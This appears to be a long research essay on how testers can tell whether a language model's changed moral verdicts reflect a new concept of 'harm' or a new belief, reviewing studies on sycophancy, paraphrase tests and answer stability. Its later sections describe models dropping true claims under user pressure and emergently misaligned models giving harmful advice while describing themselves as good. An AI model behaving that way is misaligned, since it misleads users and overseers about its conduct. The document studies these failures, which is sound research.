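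A model that meets E in a prompt can consider where the claim came from and whether the user is trying to trick it. During fine-tuning, it can't question each document in the same way unless the training examples include such questioning. Repeating a claim may also give it more influence than a single mention would. And training on documents about suffering authors may change a model's tone, its caution and its willingness to side with complainants, even though the documents contain no argument for these changes. This resembles Rupert's example of everyday experience that changes how readily people apply a concept without giving them an argument.

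Prompting and training can have very different effects on a model's moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small Gemma model argue about them. The model compared its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it judged better. Separately, the researchers put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. They then measured how often the model's verdict on an ambiguous dilemma flipped when the two options swapped places, how often it sided with whichever party to a conflict was telling the story, and how often it accepted a user's framing of a problem.

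| | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |

Both methods made the verdicts steadier, but the examples also reduced siding with the narrator and greatly increased acceptance of the user's framing. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers chose the four examples to target particular behaviors rather than drawing them from the training material. Still, it would be risky to assume that the effects of a prompt predict the side effects of training.

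A tester can measure the usual gap between supposition and training by using ten claims that involve no value term, such as that a certain glue causes rashes. The tester writes training documents about each claim, in the same style and number as those about reviews. The tester then asks the earlier version how confident it is that a user of the glue will get a rash, supposing that the documents are right, trains a copy on the documents, and asks the copy how confident it is. If the two answers differ by at most 0.1 for all ten claims, a difference of 0.65 for the review is unlikely to come from the method alone. If they often differ by 0.5, the procedure reveals little about reviews either.

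### Evidence or pressure?

A model can also change its answer because a user keeps insisting. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. A tester who looks only at the answers before and after may not be able to tell whether the model gave in to the user or learned from them.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to make models abandon five settled claims, including that the Earth is round, that people landed on the Moon and that 2 + 2 = 4. Over 20 turns, a user gave no evidence about the claim itself, but appealed to friendship and trust, exploited the model's earlier concessions and questioned whether a language model can know anything. The researchers counted a model as giving in if it affirmed the false claim or suspended judgment in at least one of five runs. They tested eight models in October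 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, and found ways to make all of them give in.

The successors held out longer. Some rejected appeals to friendship that had worked on the older models, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They were more vulnerable to arguments about their own standing. Typically, a model conceded that its confidence was only a product of its training data, applied this concession to the claim in question, and then dropped the claim. The models that gave in could have kept the claim while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument, but none did.

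Sokol and colleagues describe these as general skeptical arguments, as distinct from evidence against a particular claim. But a reminder that a model can't check its sources is at least an attempt to undermine its grounds for belief, so the models weren't obviously wrong to take it seriously. Their mistake is easier to see if we apply the argument to other claims. If a model shouldn't trust its training about the shape of the Earth, it shouldn't trust it about the location of Paris either. A tester can ask about Paris at the end of the same conversation. A model that still places Paris in France but no longer says that the Earth is round has not applied the argument consistently, and has more likely given in to pressure.

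The results don't establish that any model lost a belief. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that a model marked as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model may play along without saying so. They also didn't test people, who sometimes play along too, and they left out moral claims. Models might give up a verdict on harsh reviews more easily than a belief about the shape of the Earth, since reasonable people disagree about harsh reviews.

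The study by Geng and colleagues did include moral questions, and its results make it hard to attribute most of the change to evidence. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its positions in open debate. It changed 63% to 66% when another model appealed to empathy, to the opinions of high-status people or to what is normal or expected, which is not far below the figure for relevant facts. For DeepSeek V3.1, relevant facts were the least effective of the five techniques. An appeal to a respected person's opinion can be legitimate evidence, and a moral argument can be a good one, but the researchers didn't check whether the positions changed more when the arguments were better.

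After reading three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on ten political topics. Geng and colleagues then blanked out the 200 sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to the topic of the question, and Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers. They conclude that the general slant of a text matters more than the specific information in it. But the relevant sentences and the rest of the text each seem to have been enough on their own, because Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences from the conservative texts. The researchers also note that picking out sentences by similarity of wording and meaning may miss relevant information. For example, a chapter on the dangers of central government can bear on gun control without mentioning guns.

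Text that has no bearing on a question can also change the answer. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 openly available models whether true statements, such as that Surat is in India, were correct. They then asked again after giving the models 100 statements about invented places, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The models now rejected 59% of the statements about real cities that they had first accepted. Statements about familiar fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, had a smaller effect. The study didn't compare these results with the effect of 100 ordinary true statements, so part of the change may come from having a long list in the prompt. The models were also small, and larger ones may change their answers less.

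Dies and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from others using the models' internal activity. When they retrained it to count the invented statements as true, its classification changed for only about 2% of the real city statements. This suggests that the models still separated most true statements from false ones internally while their answers wavered. The support is weak, though, because retraining a classifier is quite different from adding text to a prompt.

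To separate the effect of evidence from the effect of pressure, a tester can have four conversations of about the same length with the earlier version. In the first, the user presents the studies calmly. In the second, the user gives no studies but insists, flatters and complains. The third combines the two, and the fourth is about gardening. If confidence in S goes from 0.10 to 0.80 after the studies and stays near 0.10 after the insistence and the gardening, the model is responding to evidence. If insistence alone raises it to 0.70, the rise after the studies is weak evidence of that, since the model might have agreed with almost anything.

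If a real conversation caused the change, the tester can replay it twice, first without the factual claims but in the same tone, then with the claims but without the pleading. This test is needed even if the later version is steady, because the model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained became steadier but sided with the narrator nearly as often as before.

### New concepts can have good reasons too

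Even without any pressure, a change that follows evidence need not be a change of belief. Astronomers redefined "planet" after finding an object beyond Neptune that was about as large as Pluto. If the discovery had turned out to be an imaging error, they might have kept the old definition. Their usage depended on evidence and would have passed a simple version of the test, even though the word's meaning had changed.

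The same could happen with "harm". Suppose a model reads that brain scans show the same activity in people with hurt feelings as in people with sprained ankles, and concludes that the same word should cover both. If it then learns that the scans were faulty, it goes back to its old usage. Its verdict on reviews weakens, just as it would if the model had believed that reviews cause illness and then lost its evidence for that.

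A tester can catch this by checking the clear cases. If the scans persuade the model to count hurt feelings as harm, its verdict on the hour's sulk over chess will rise and fall with its verdict on reviews. In the model that believed the studies of illness, only the verdict on reviews changes. The tester can also check what kind of claim E is. Medical findings about authors bear on what reviews do to people, while an argument about how broadly a word should apply bears on what to call those effects. The brain scans are hard to classify because they are facts used in an argument about a word.

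Topey thinks rational speakers should anticipate changes in how a word is used. Asking the earlier version about harm "as you use the word now" also makes it less likely to do this. This wording won't always work, because a model may be unable to identify the limits of its present usage.

### Moral beliefs that no finding could overturn

A model might come to accept that deceiving people harms them even if they never find out and nothing else in their lives changes. No medical study or survey could show whether the model was right to accept this, because the claim is about deception that has no further effects. An evidence test that counted only empirical findings would classify every such change as a changed concept.

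Helton's view doesn't require this. There may be no possible evidence against the claim that nothing is both round and square. Helton still allows it to be a belief, because someone who holds it never fails to revise it in response to counter-evidence. So if no finding is relevant to a moral view, we can't deny that it is a belief just because findings don't change it. Helton also counts revision in response to argument, as when someone who believes in God becomes convinced that the suffering in the world is inconsistent with God's existence.

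For basic moral claims, E should therefore be an argument, such as "You would object to being deceived if you knew about it. Finding out would hurt because the deception was already bad for you." The tester asks the earlier version how confident it would be in the claim if the argument were sound, then presents an objection, such as that people can dislike things that don't harm them. A model that changed its mind because of the argument should lose some confidence once it accepts the objection.

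As a control, a tester can write several bad arguments that are as fluent and as long as the sound ones but contain a flaw that the earlier version of the model identifies when asked about it directly. If the bad arguments raise the model's confidence in the claim as much as the sound ones do, the model is probably responding to style.

This procedure can show that a moral verdict changes in response to reasons, but it is less useful for telling whether those reasons changed a concept or a belief. The case of undiscovered deception specifies every fact, so by Carnap's criterion a new verdict on it is a change of meaning. Yet two philosophers who disagree about the case usually think that they are disagreeing about harm and that either could be mistaken, much as Heck says people have disagreed about what marriage is. A tester can still check whether the later version treats the earlier one's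 verdict as false, or as true in another sense of "harm".

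## Does the model accept paraphrases of the old and the new usage as equivalent?

In the paraphrase test, a tester spells out the old and the new sense of a value term and asks each version of a model about both. For "harms", a paraphrase of the old usage is "sets back someone's interests", where interests include health, safety and property. A paraphrase of the new usage is "sets back someone's interests or hurts their feelings".

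The tester first asks each version whether "harms", as it now uses the word, means the same as each paraphrase. Models often give the answer a user seems to want, so it helps to also ask which paraphrase is closer. The tester then gives each version the same cases in three wordings, one with "harms" and one with each paraphrase in its place, using a new conversation each time. If a paraphrase captures what the version means by "harms", substituting it should not change the verdicts.

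These are the answers we would expect in the ideal case, where "changed belief" again means that the later version has come to believe that harsh reviews cause lasting illness:

| Question | Earlier version | Later version, changed concept | Later version, changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "harms" mean "sets back someone's interests"? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does "harms" mean "sets back someone's interests or hurts their feelings"? | No | Yes | No |
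| A harsh review harms its author | No | Yes | Yes |
| A harsh review sets back its author's interests | No | No | Yes |
| A harsh review sets back its author's interests or hurts the author's feelings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Losing at chess and sulking for an hour harmed Ana | No | Yes | No |
| It set back Ana's interests | No | No | No |
| It set back Ana's interests or hurt her feelings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

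After a change of belief, the model answers "yes" to all three sentences about the review, so those answers can't show which paraphrase fits the model's use of "harms". The answers about the chess game can, because the model answers "no" when asked whether losing harmed Ana or set back her interests, but "yes" when asked whether it hurt her feelings.

The sentences without the word "harms" are just as useful, because the version with a changed concept agrees with the earlier version on all of them, while the version with a changed belief disagrees about whether a harsh review sets back the author's interests.

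### Barring the word

This way of comparing two speakers comes from work on verbal disputes, in which people agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the words for them. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on which of two senses "go round" has, and anyone who accepts this distinction has nothing left to argue about. He does if it means being to the squirrel's north, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, then behind it.

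A common criterion counts a dispute over a sentence S as verbal if S is equivalent by definition to S1 for one party and to S2 for the other, and the parties agree about both S1 and S2. In the changed-concept column, S1 is "A harsh review sets back its author's interests", which both versions deny. S2 adds hurt feelings as an alternative, and both versions accept it. Chalmers thinks meeting this criterion is plausibly enough to make a dispute verbal, but that many verbal disputes don't meet it because the speakers have no definitions to offer. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus could agree on all the biology without either being able to define "fish".

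For such cases Chalmers proposes the method of elimination:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there is none, it is wholly verbal, unless the parties have run out of words in which to state their disagreement.

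Roughly, one disagreement is part of another if settling the first, either way, would lead reasonable parties to settle the second the same way. People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and argue about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck. In a dispute over whether Pluto is a planet, the parties will struggle to find a comparable disagreement they can state without the word "planet".

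For the harsh review, a tester bars the words "harm" and "damage" and asks both versions whether harsh reviews cause lasting illness, cost authors money, or upset authors for an evening. If a belief has changed, the versions disagree about illness. This is part of their original disagreement about whether the review is harmful, because the earlier version would call the review harmful if it accepted the claim about illness, and the later version would stop doing so if it no longer accepted that claim. If only the concept has changed, the versions agree on all three claims.

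The two versions might still disagree about whether there is a reason to soften a truthful review that would upset its author. The tester can ask the earlier version to suppose that there is such a reason. If it still answers that the review does no harm, the moral disagreement is separate from the disagreement about the word "harm". If it now answers that the review does harm, the versions had a moral disagreement all along, which a tester who reported only a new concept would miss.

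Some sentences settle a dispute only by settling how to use a word. If both versions of the model accepted that dictionaries now list hurt feelings under "harm", they might agree about the review without learning anything about reviews. Chalmers excludes such sentences for this reason.

### Harm-1 and harm-2

When people argue about what something is, Chalmers recommends a special case of elimination that he calls the subscript gambit. For example, one philosopher might say that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. We can call these freedom-1 and freedom-2 and ask what the philosophers still disagree about. They might disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, which would be a real disagreement. Or they might agree about what each kind of freedom is worth, in which case they were only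 arguing about how to use the word "freedom".

Harm-1 means setting back someone's interests, and harm-2 also includes hurting their feelings. After a change of concept, both versions classify the review as doing harm-2 but not harm-1. After a change of belief, only the later version classifies it as doing harm-1. The tester can then ask how much each kind matters, for example whether an editor should cut a passage that does only harm-2. Two versions that give the same answers to all these questions may still each label their own usage the real meaning of "harm". Chalmers thinks this remaining dispute is pointless if we are interested in reviews and authors.

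He makes an exception for contexts where something depends on the word itself, such as laws, contracts and labels like "torture". An instruction such as "avoid harm" is plausibly one of these, since what it rules out depends on whether the model reads "harm" as harm-1 or harm-2.

Elimination also has a limit that affects how to report its results. Suppose the people arguing about the squirrel both use "go round" in whatever sense their community gives it. They then mean the same thing by it, and one of them is mistaken about what it means. Chalmers still calls their dispute verbal, in a broad sense, because it arises from a disagreement about meaning. So elimination can't distinguish a model that has acquired a new concept of harm from one that defers to English speakers and has changed its belief about what they mean by "harm". The clear-case test has the same problem, as Burge's arthritis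 patient showed.

People can also run out of words for stating a moral disagreement. A Kantian and a consequentialist may agree on every nonmoral fact about an action and disagree about whether it is right. If we bar "right", they can restate the disagreement with "ought", but if we bar every similar word too, they can't state it at all. Chalmers suggests that they may have reached a "bedrock" concept, one so basic that nothing more basic could clarify the dispute, so he doesn't conclude that they were arguing about a word. He has no foolproof way of identifying such concepts, and philosophers disagree about which moral concepts qualify, if any do.

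"Harmful" is safer than "wrong" in this respect, because many arguments about harm concern illness, money and distress. But when a deception is never discovered, the only way to restate the disagreement may be to ask whether the deception is bad for the person deceived. If two versions of the model disagree only about that, elimination has not shown that their disagreement is verbal.

### Same cases, different meanings

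Two paraphrases can apply to the same things and still differ in meaning, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" do. Suppose a model believes that hurt feelings always damage a person's health slightly. It will then give the same verdicts on everyday cases whichever paraphrase we swap in, even if it uses "harms" only for setbacks to interests. Each case description should therefore rule out any further effects, as in the clear-case test, however unlikely the model finds this, because Carnap's standard for synonymy covers all possible cases.

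The converse mistake is to infer a difference in meaning from a difference in application. Chalmers points out that people who disagree about whether Simpson is a murderer can mean the same thing by "murderer", even though they apply it to different sets of people. Similarly, two versions of a model may disagree about which real events do harm because they disagree about what happened.

On some views, two expressions can apply to the same things in every possible case and still differ in meaning. Chalmers argues that the equivalence in the common criterion must hold by definition. Otherwise, disputes in mathematics would count as verbal, because true mathematical claims are true in every possible case. This rarely matters for a tester, because a model that applied "harms" and a paraphrase alike in every describable case would follow the instruction "avoid harm" the same way under either wording.

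A more practical worry is that the words in the paraphrase, like those in the descriptions of cases, may have changed meaning too. Suppose training on documents about suffering authors has led a model to count peace of mind among a person's interests. The model will still accept "sets back someone's interests" as a paraphrase of "harms", so the tester won't see that its concept of harm has widened. To catch this, the tester can ask the model before and after training whether an hour's sulk sets back someone's interests. If the answers differ, the tester should use a more specific paraphrase, such as "injures someone, makes them ill or costs them money". Chalmers similarly advises people in a dispute to bar the new word as well and start again.

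### Why a correct paraphrase can look wrong

The philosopher G. E. Moore raised a puzzle about definitions that C. H. Langford later named the paradox of analysis. If "brother" means the same as "male sibling", then "A brother is a male sibling" should be no more informative than "A brother is a brother". Yet it seems more informative. So it seems that an analysis cannot be both correct and informative.

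One response is that a person can understand two synonymous expressions and still doubt that they mean the same thing. If so, a model's "no" is weak evidence that a paraphrase fails. Such doubt is especially likely with a word like "harm", whose definition philosophers dispute. A model trained on these disputes may answer "no" to any proposed definition because it can recall a counterexample.

Models have trouble with definitions even where experts agree. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but rejected some correct definitions and often failed to notice when a definition was incomplete. The old paraphrase of "harms" is the new one with a part missing, so a model whose concept has widened might accept the old paraphrase because it doesn't notice the omission.

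The tester should look at how acceptance changes between versions rather than how high it is. Suppose the earlier version accepts the old paraphrase 60% of the time and the new one 20%, while the later version accepts the old one 25% of the time and the new one 65%. Neither version accepts either paraphrase consistently, but acceptance has clearly shifted toward the new one. Pairs such as "brother" and "male sibling" can serve as a control. If acceptance of these also falls, the later version has become less likely to accept definitions in general.

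### Saying what a word means and using it

An explicit question about meaning tests both whether a model has the relevant knowledge of language and whether it can report how that knowledge applies to the example, as *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) points out.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured how closely models' stated judgments match the probabilities they assign. They showed 21 openly available models pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not, and asked which was better English. They also computed which sentence each model was more likely to produce. Most models did well by both measures, but the measures often favored different sentences. Agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second experiment,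 on predicting the next word, likewise found no sign that models had special access to their own probabilities.

These experiments tested grammar and word prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model would treat the meaning of "harm". *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) considers the possibility that a model's explicit judgments draw on factual knowledge about language that is separate from what it uses to produce text. If that is right, a model could describe the dictionary meaning of "harm" correctly while classifying posts by a different standard.

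Swapping the paraphrase into the model's own tasks avoids relying on the model's description of itself. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test, which they call plug-in evaluation, on invented words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to a small Gemma model and trained only the model's representation of that word, so that using it in a request produced, for example, a single-sentence answer. They then asked the model what the word meant, replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description, and checked whether the behavior stayed the same.

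Averaged across seven invented words, the word itself closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behavior and the training examples. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from the Gemma model's questionnaire answers, closed 83%. The first synonym the Gemma model gave closed only 25%.

Some of the synonyms were strange. For the word that produced single-sentence answers, the model generated "lack", and asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and much larger model. Some sensible synonyms hardly worked. For a word that produced long answers, "lengthy" closed 13% of the gap and "detailed" made answers slightly shorter.

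A paraphrase that seems obvious to people may not preserve a model's behavior. Wording can also preserve the behavior without being a paraphrase in the ordinary sense. Hewitt and colleagues obtained a description of their word for wrong answers that worked better than the word itself. But the description told the model to reply with random words and misspellings, which makes answers wrong but is not what "wrong" means. For "harms", it is safer to have people write the paraphrases and the tester check them on cases than to adopt whatever wording best reproduces the verdicts.

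### Old meanings interfere with new ones

In the subscript gambit, a tester asks a model to use a word in a stipulated sense. A familiar word still carries its old associations, and two experiments from 2026 measured how much those associations matter.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapted the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the color of the ink when the printed word names a different color. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer was "forest", and the tempting one was "hospital". In the control prompt, a word with weak associations such as "class" replaced "doctor", and everything else stayed the same. For each prompt, Wang computed a score S and then the interference Δ:

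- S = log P(correct word) − log P(tempting word)
- Δ = average S in the control prompts − S with the familiar word

A positive Δ means that the familiar word's old meaning weakened the model's preference for the correct answer. Wang tested 176 such redefinitions in four formats, including a game rule and a glossary entry, on 11 openly available models. The average Δ was positive for all 11, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. Since these values are natural logarithms, the odds of the correct word fell by a factor of roughly 4 to 15.

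This interference doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. For "doctor" in the glossary format, one Gemma model still rated "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital", compared with about 17 million times as likely with neutral words. Interference was smallest when a word took on its opposite's meaning and largest for arbitrary changes like "doctor" to "forest". Except with opposites, it was greater when the old association was stronger. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and interference tended to be weaker in the larger ones and in those trained to follow instructions, so current models may show less of it. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) likewise reports that models generally follow a definition in the prompt when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

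Interference would matter most in borderline cases, where a small influence can change the verdict. "Harm-1" is therefore a poor label, since it contains the word whose associations the tester wants to exclude. An invented word, or a bland label such as "condition A", should work better. Every prompt also needs to include the definition. According to *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), a recent DeepSeek model answered 44% of questions wrongly when a document used a common word in a special sense and the definition was missing, compared with 15% for words in their usual sense. The model's confidence was not a reliable sign of these errors.

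A definition can also lose its effect because of what comes after it. In the study by Goworek and Dubossarsky, where one Qwen model learned from the prompt to write "letter" for "mouse", they added a single sentence between the definition and the test. Without any definition, such sentences made little difference. After one, the result depended on how the two were related:

- A sentence that used "letter" where "mouse" belongs, such as "The letter eats crumbs", left the definition's effect intact.
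- A sentence that used "letter" normally weakened the effect.
- A sentence that put "mouse" where "letter" belongs reversed the model's preference, just as an ordinary use of "mouse" did.

If a tester defines condition A and then describes someone who "was not harmed", the description may undo the definition in the same way. The safest prompt contains one definition and one case, neither of which uses the word "harm".

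Goworek and Dubossarsky caution that their task measured which word the model produced, and that this may differ from how it interpreted the word. In one variant, they told the model to change only how it read the words, not how it wrote them, and later sentences still had much the same pattern of effects. A model that followed this instruction would have kept writing "mouse", so the completions are probably a poor guide to interpretation. Asking the model to judge described cases comes closer to measuring what it takes a word to cover.

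### Rewording that should and shouldn't matter

Models sometimes change their answer to a paraphrased question only because the wording is different. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 scenarios about insurance claims, such as whether a satellite navigation system counts as a car "accessory". They asked about each claim in nine ways. Some reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the policyholder was not covered, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. None of these changes affects whether the policy covers the claim, but only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment in all nine wordings.

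Some of the wordings combined "disagree" with "not", which confuses people too. Even without the four most disruptive wordings, judgments were unanimous only 33% of the time. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4 was more consistent, giving the same judgment in at least eight of the nine wordings for about half the scenarios.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found the opposite fault. When a small rewording greatly changed a scenario's meaning, the models' ratings changed less than people's. The researchers reworded 30 moral scenarios this way and had 374 people and four models rate how ethical each action was, from −4 to 4. In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". Changing this to "to shave him" raised the average human rating from −2.94 to 0.48,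 but GPT-4o-mini's only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all scenarios, human ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, and the other three models' by 0.75 to 1.25.

The paraphrase test could be spoiled by an oversensitive model, which may reject a good paraphrase because the sentence looks different, or by an inattentive one, which may accept a bad paraphrase because it looks the same. Newer models probably make both mistakes less often, but two controls are easy enough to include anyway. The first rewords the questions without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "author" with "writer". If this changes 8% of verdicts and swapping in the old paraphrase changes 9%, the paraphrase has preserved the verdicts as well as could be expected. The second uses a paraphrase that looks right but isn't, such as "sets back someone's interests or spares their feelings".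 A version that still answers "yes" about Ana's sulk under that wording has not processed the wording carefully.

### Which model should judge?

The results on grammar give little support for having each version judge what its own words mean. Song and colleagues found that a model's stated preferences predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model, such as one that differed only in its random starting point. The correlation was only about 0.03 lower for unrelated models. But none of their models had just learned to use a word differently, and an outside judge can't know about such a change unless the tester shows it some of the verdicts.

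The earlier version is a reasonable choice for testing the old paraphrase because training has not yet affected how it interprets "interests" or "feelings". It can also be asked whether the new paraphrase goes beyond its own use of "harms", but it has no direct access to the later usage. Only the later version can be asked whether it now treats the earlier verdict on the review as false. However, its interpretation of the paraphrases may have shifted along with its interpretation of "harms", and it may describe the old usage in terms of the new one.

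An unrelated model gives the tester a fixed standard, since the training that changed the later version did not affect it. However, its own concept of harm may match neither version's. The tester can reduce this problem by hiding the word "harmful". The tester shows the unrelated model descriptions of forty events, with the twenty that one version called harmful marked "A" and the other twenty marked "B", and asks it to choose the paraphrase that best fits the events marked "A". The tester then repeats this with the other version's verdicts, without revealing which version is which.

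Suppose it matches the earlier verdicts to "sets back someone's interests" and the later ones to the paraphrase that adds hurt feelings, but the later version defines "harms" as only "sets back someone's interests". The later version may be repeating a definition it no longer follows. Before concluding this, the tester should check whether the later version counts hurt feelings as a setback to someone's interests. If it does, its definition and its verdicts agree.

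## Could the answers change while concept and belief stay the same?

The three tests use a model's answers as evidence of what it means and what it believes. But answers can also change because of a new answering policy or random variation, and a tester who considers only concepts and beliefs will mistake these changes for a change in one or the other.

### How much verdicts vary on their own

People often judge the same moral dilemma differently a week later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could save five people by causing one person's death. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later with only the characters' names changed. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two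 points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse.

New reasons seem to explain few of these changes. A week later, 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, and those who had changed a rating between the first two sessions were more likely to change it again. If a good argument had caused the first change, the new rating should have lasted. People who reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas made only about a sixth of the changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that some of the instability may be measurement error, since people may take an online survey less seriously than a real decision. Either way, one person's change from "should" to "should not" is poor evidence of a changed moral concept.

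For a model, the baseline rate at which answers to a repeated question differ depends on how settled the verdict is. If a version answers "yes" with probability p, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is about 2% when p is 0.99 and 50% when p is 0.5, so random variation matters most for borderline cases.

Random variation is also equally likely to change a verdict in either direction, because "yes" followed by "no" has the same probability as "no" followed by "yes", p(1 − p). Suppose a tester puts 200 borderline cases to each version once, and 28 verdicts differ, which is again 14%. By chance alone, the numbers of changes toward "yes" and toward "no" will typically differ by about √28, or 5. Chance could easily produce a split of 15 to 13, but a split of 26 to 2 needs another explanation.

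Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't measure the randomness of training. Two copies of a model that learn from the same documents in a different order can reach slightly different verdicts, and training on unrelated documents may also shift a few verdicts. The tester can train several copies in each of these ways and disregard any change no larger than the differences among them.

### When a policy looks like a belief

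The model whose developer trained it to be cautious about reviews now calls harsh reviews harmful but still says that sulking for an hour over chess harms nobody, so its concept of harm looks unchanged. But if the tester asks whether harsh reviews make authors ill, the model may again give the cautious answer, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it has acquired a belief about illness.

To catch this, the tester can ask a question whose cautious answer is "no", such as whether a newspaper could safely print that harsh reviews make authors ill. A model that believes the claim should be fairly willing to approve the sentence, while a model with trained caution would probably object. The tester can also set a task that depends on the belief without mentioning it, such as asking both versions to estimate how many days of work authors miss in the month after a harsh review. If the estimates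 are the same, the new verdict probably doesn't come from a belief about illness.

Broad policies are harder to separate from concepts. If training leads a model to call hurt feelings "harm" in every context, draw the matching conclusions and act on them, then by Carnap's criterion "harm" has a new meaning for the model, whatever the developer intended. We can recognize an answering policy only because it is narrower than a concept, changing how the model uses the word in some topics, formats or situations but not in others.

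Value words may also turn into habitual phrases. One observer of Anthropic's Claude models conjectures that training gives words such as "honest" and "care" functions that have little to do with their meanings. The models reportedly say "I have to be honest" before explaining that they are unsure whether they have feelings, although nobody had suspected them of lying. The observer also worries that if developers label a rule "care" when its real source is cost or legal risk, models may learn to use value words to justify any decision. The observer based this conjecture on impressions from conversations and could not examine the training. But a tester could easily check whether such a habit has affected the concept by giving the model clear examples of lies and truthful statements and asking which are honest. If its verdicts match an earlier version's, only its phrasing has changed.

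### Models that describe themselves as good and act badly

The quickest way to learn about a model's values would be to ask the model whether it is harmful. Two studies tested such self-descriptions on models with emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous advice on unrelated topics.

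Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to assess themselves, for example as good or evil. They asked in four ways, including an indirect one in which the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait.

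Across 15 models, including the originals, harmfulness and self-assessed harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. On scales from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.71 for harmfulness and 0.62 for self-assessed harmfulness. Their original versions scored close to 0 on both.

The models' self-assessments matched their behavior less well after the second round of training. Harmfulness in the trivia models fell only to 0.43, while self-assessed harmfulness fell to 0.14. The largest model had mostly recovered, but the two smaller ones still gave harmful answers while describing themselves as much improved. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question, so a model that usually behaved well could still score high for harmfulness.

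Two months later, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a much sharper split. They fine-tuned six copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different set of bad examples, and asked each copy 350 questions about stereotypes, risky behavior and sensitive social topics. They also showed each one two descriptions of AI systems, one clearly aligned with human values and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

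| Training examples | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice (three versions) | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three versions coherent-persona models and the other three inverted-persona models. The versions trained on bad security and legal advice were about as harmful as the first three, yet they always identified with the well-behaved system. On direct scales, the inverted-persona models were slightly less flattering about themselves, rating their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen model.

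A second task divided the models the same way. Each version was given one of its own answers and an invented answer of opposite harmfulness, and chose the one it would be more likely to give. The coherent-persona models chose their own highly harmful answers 88% to 99% of the time, but chose their own harmless answers no more often than chance. The version trained on insecure code chose its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its own highly harmful ones only 14% of the time. Versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given the same six kinds of training divided the same way, though less sharply.

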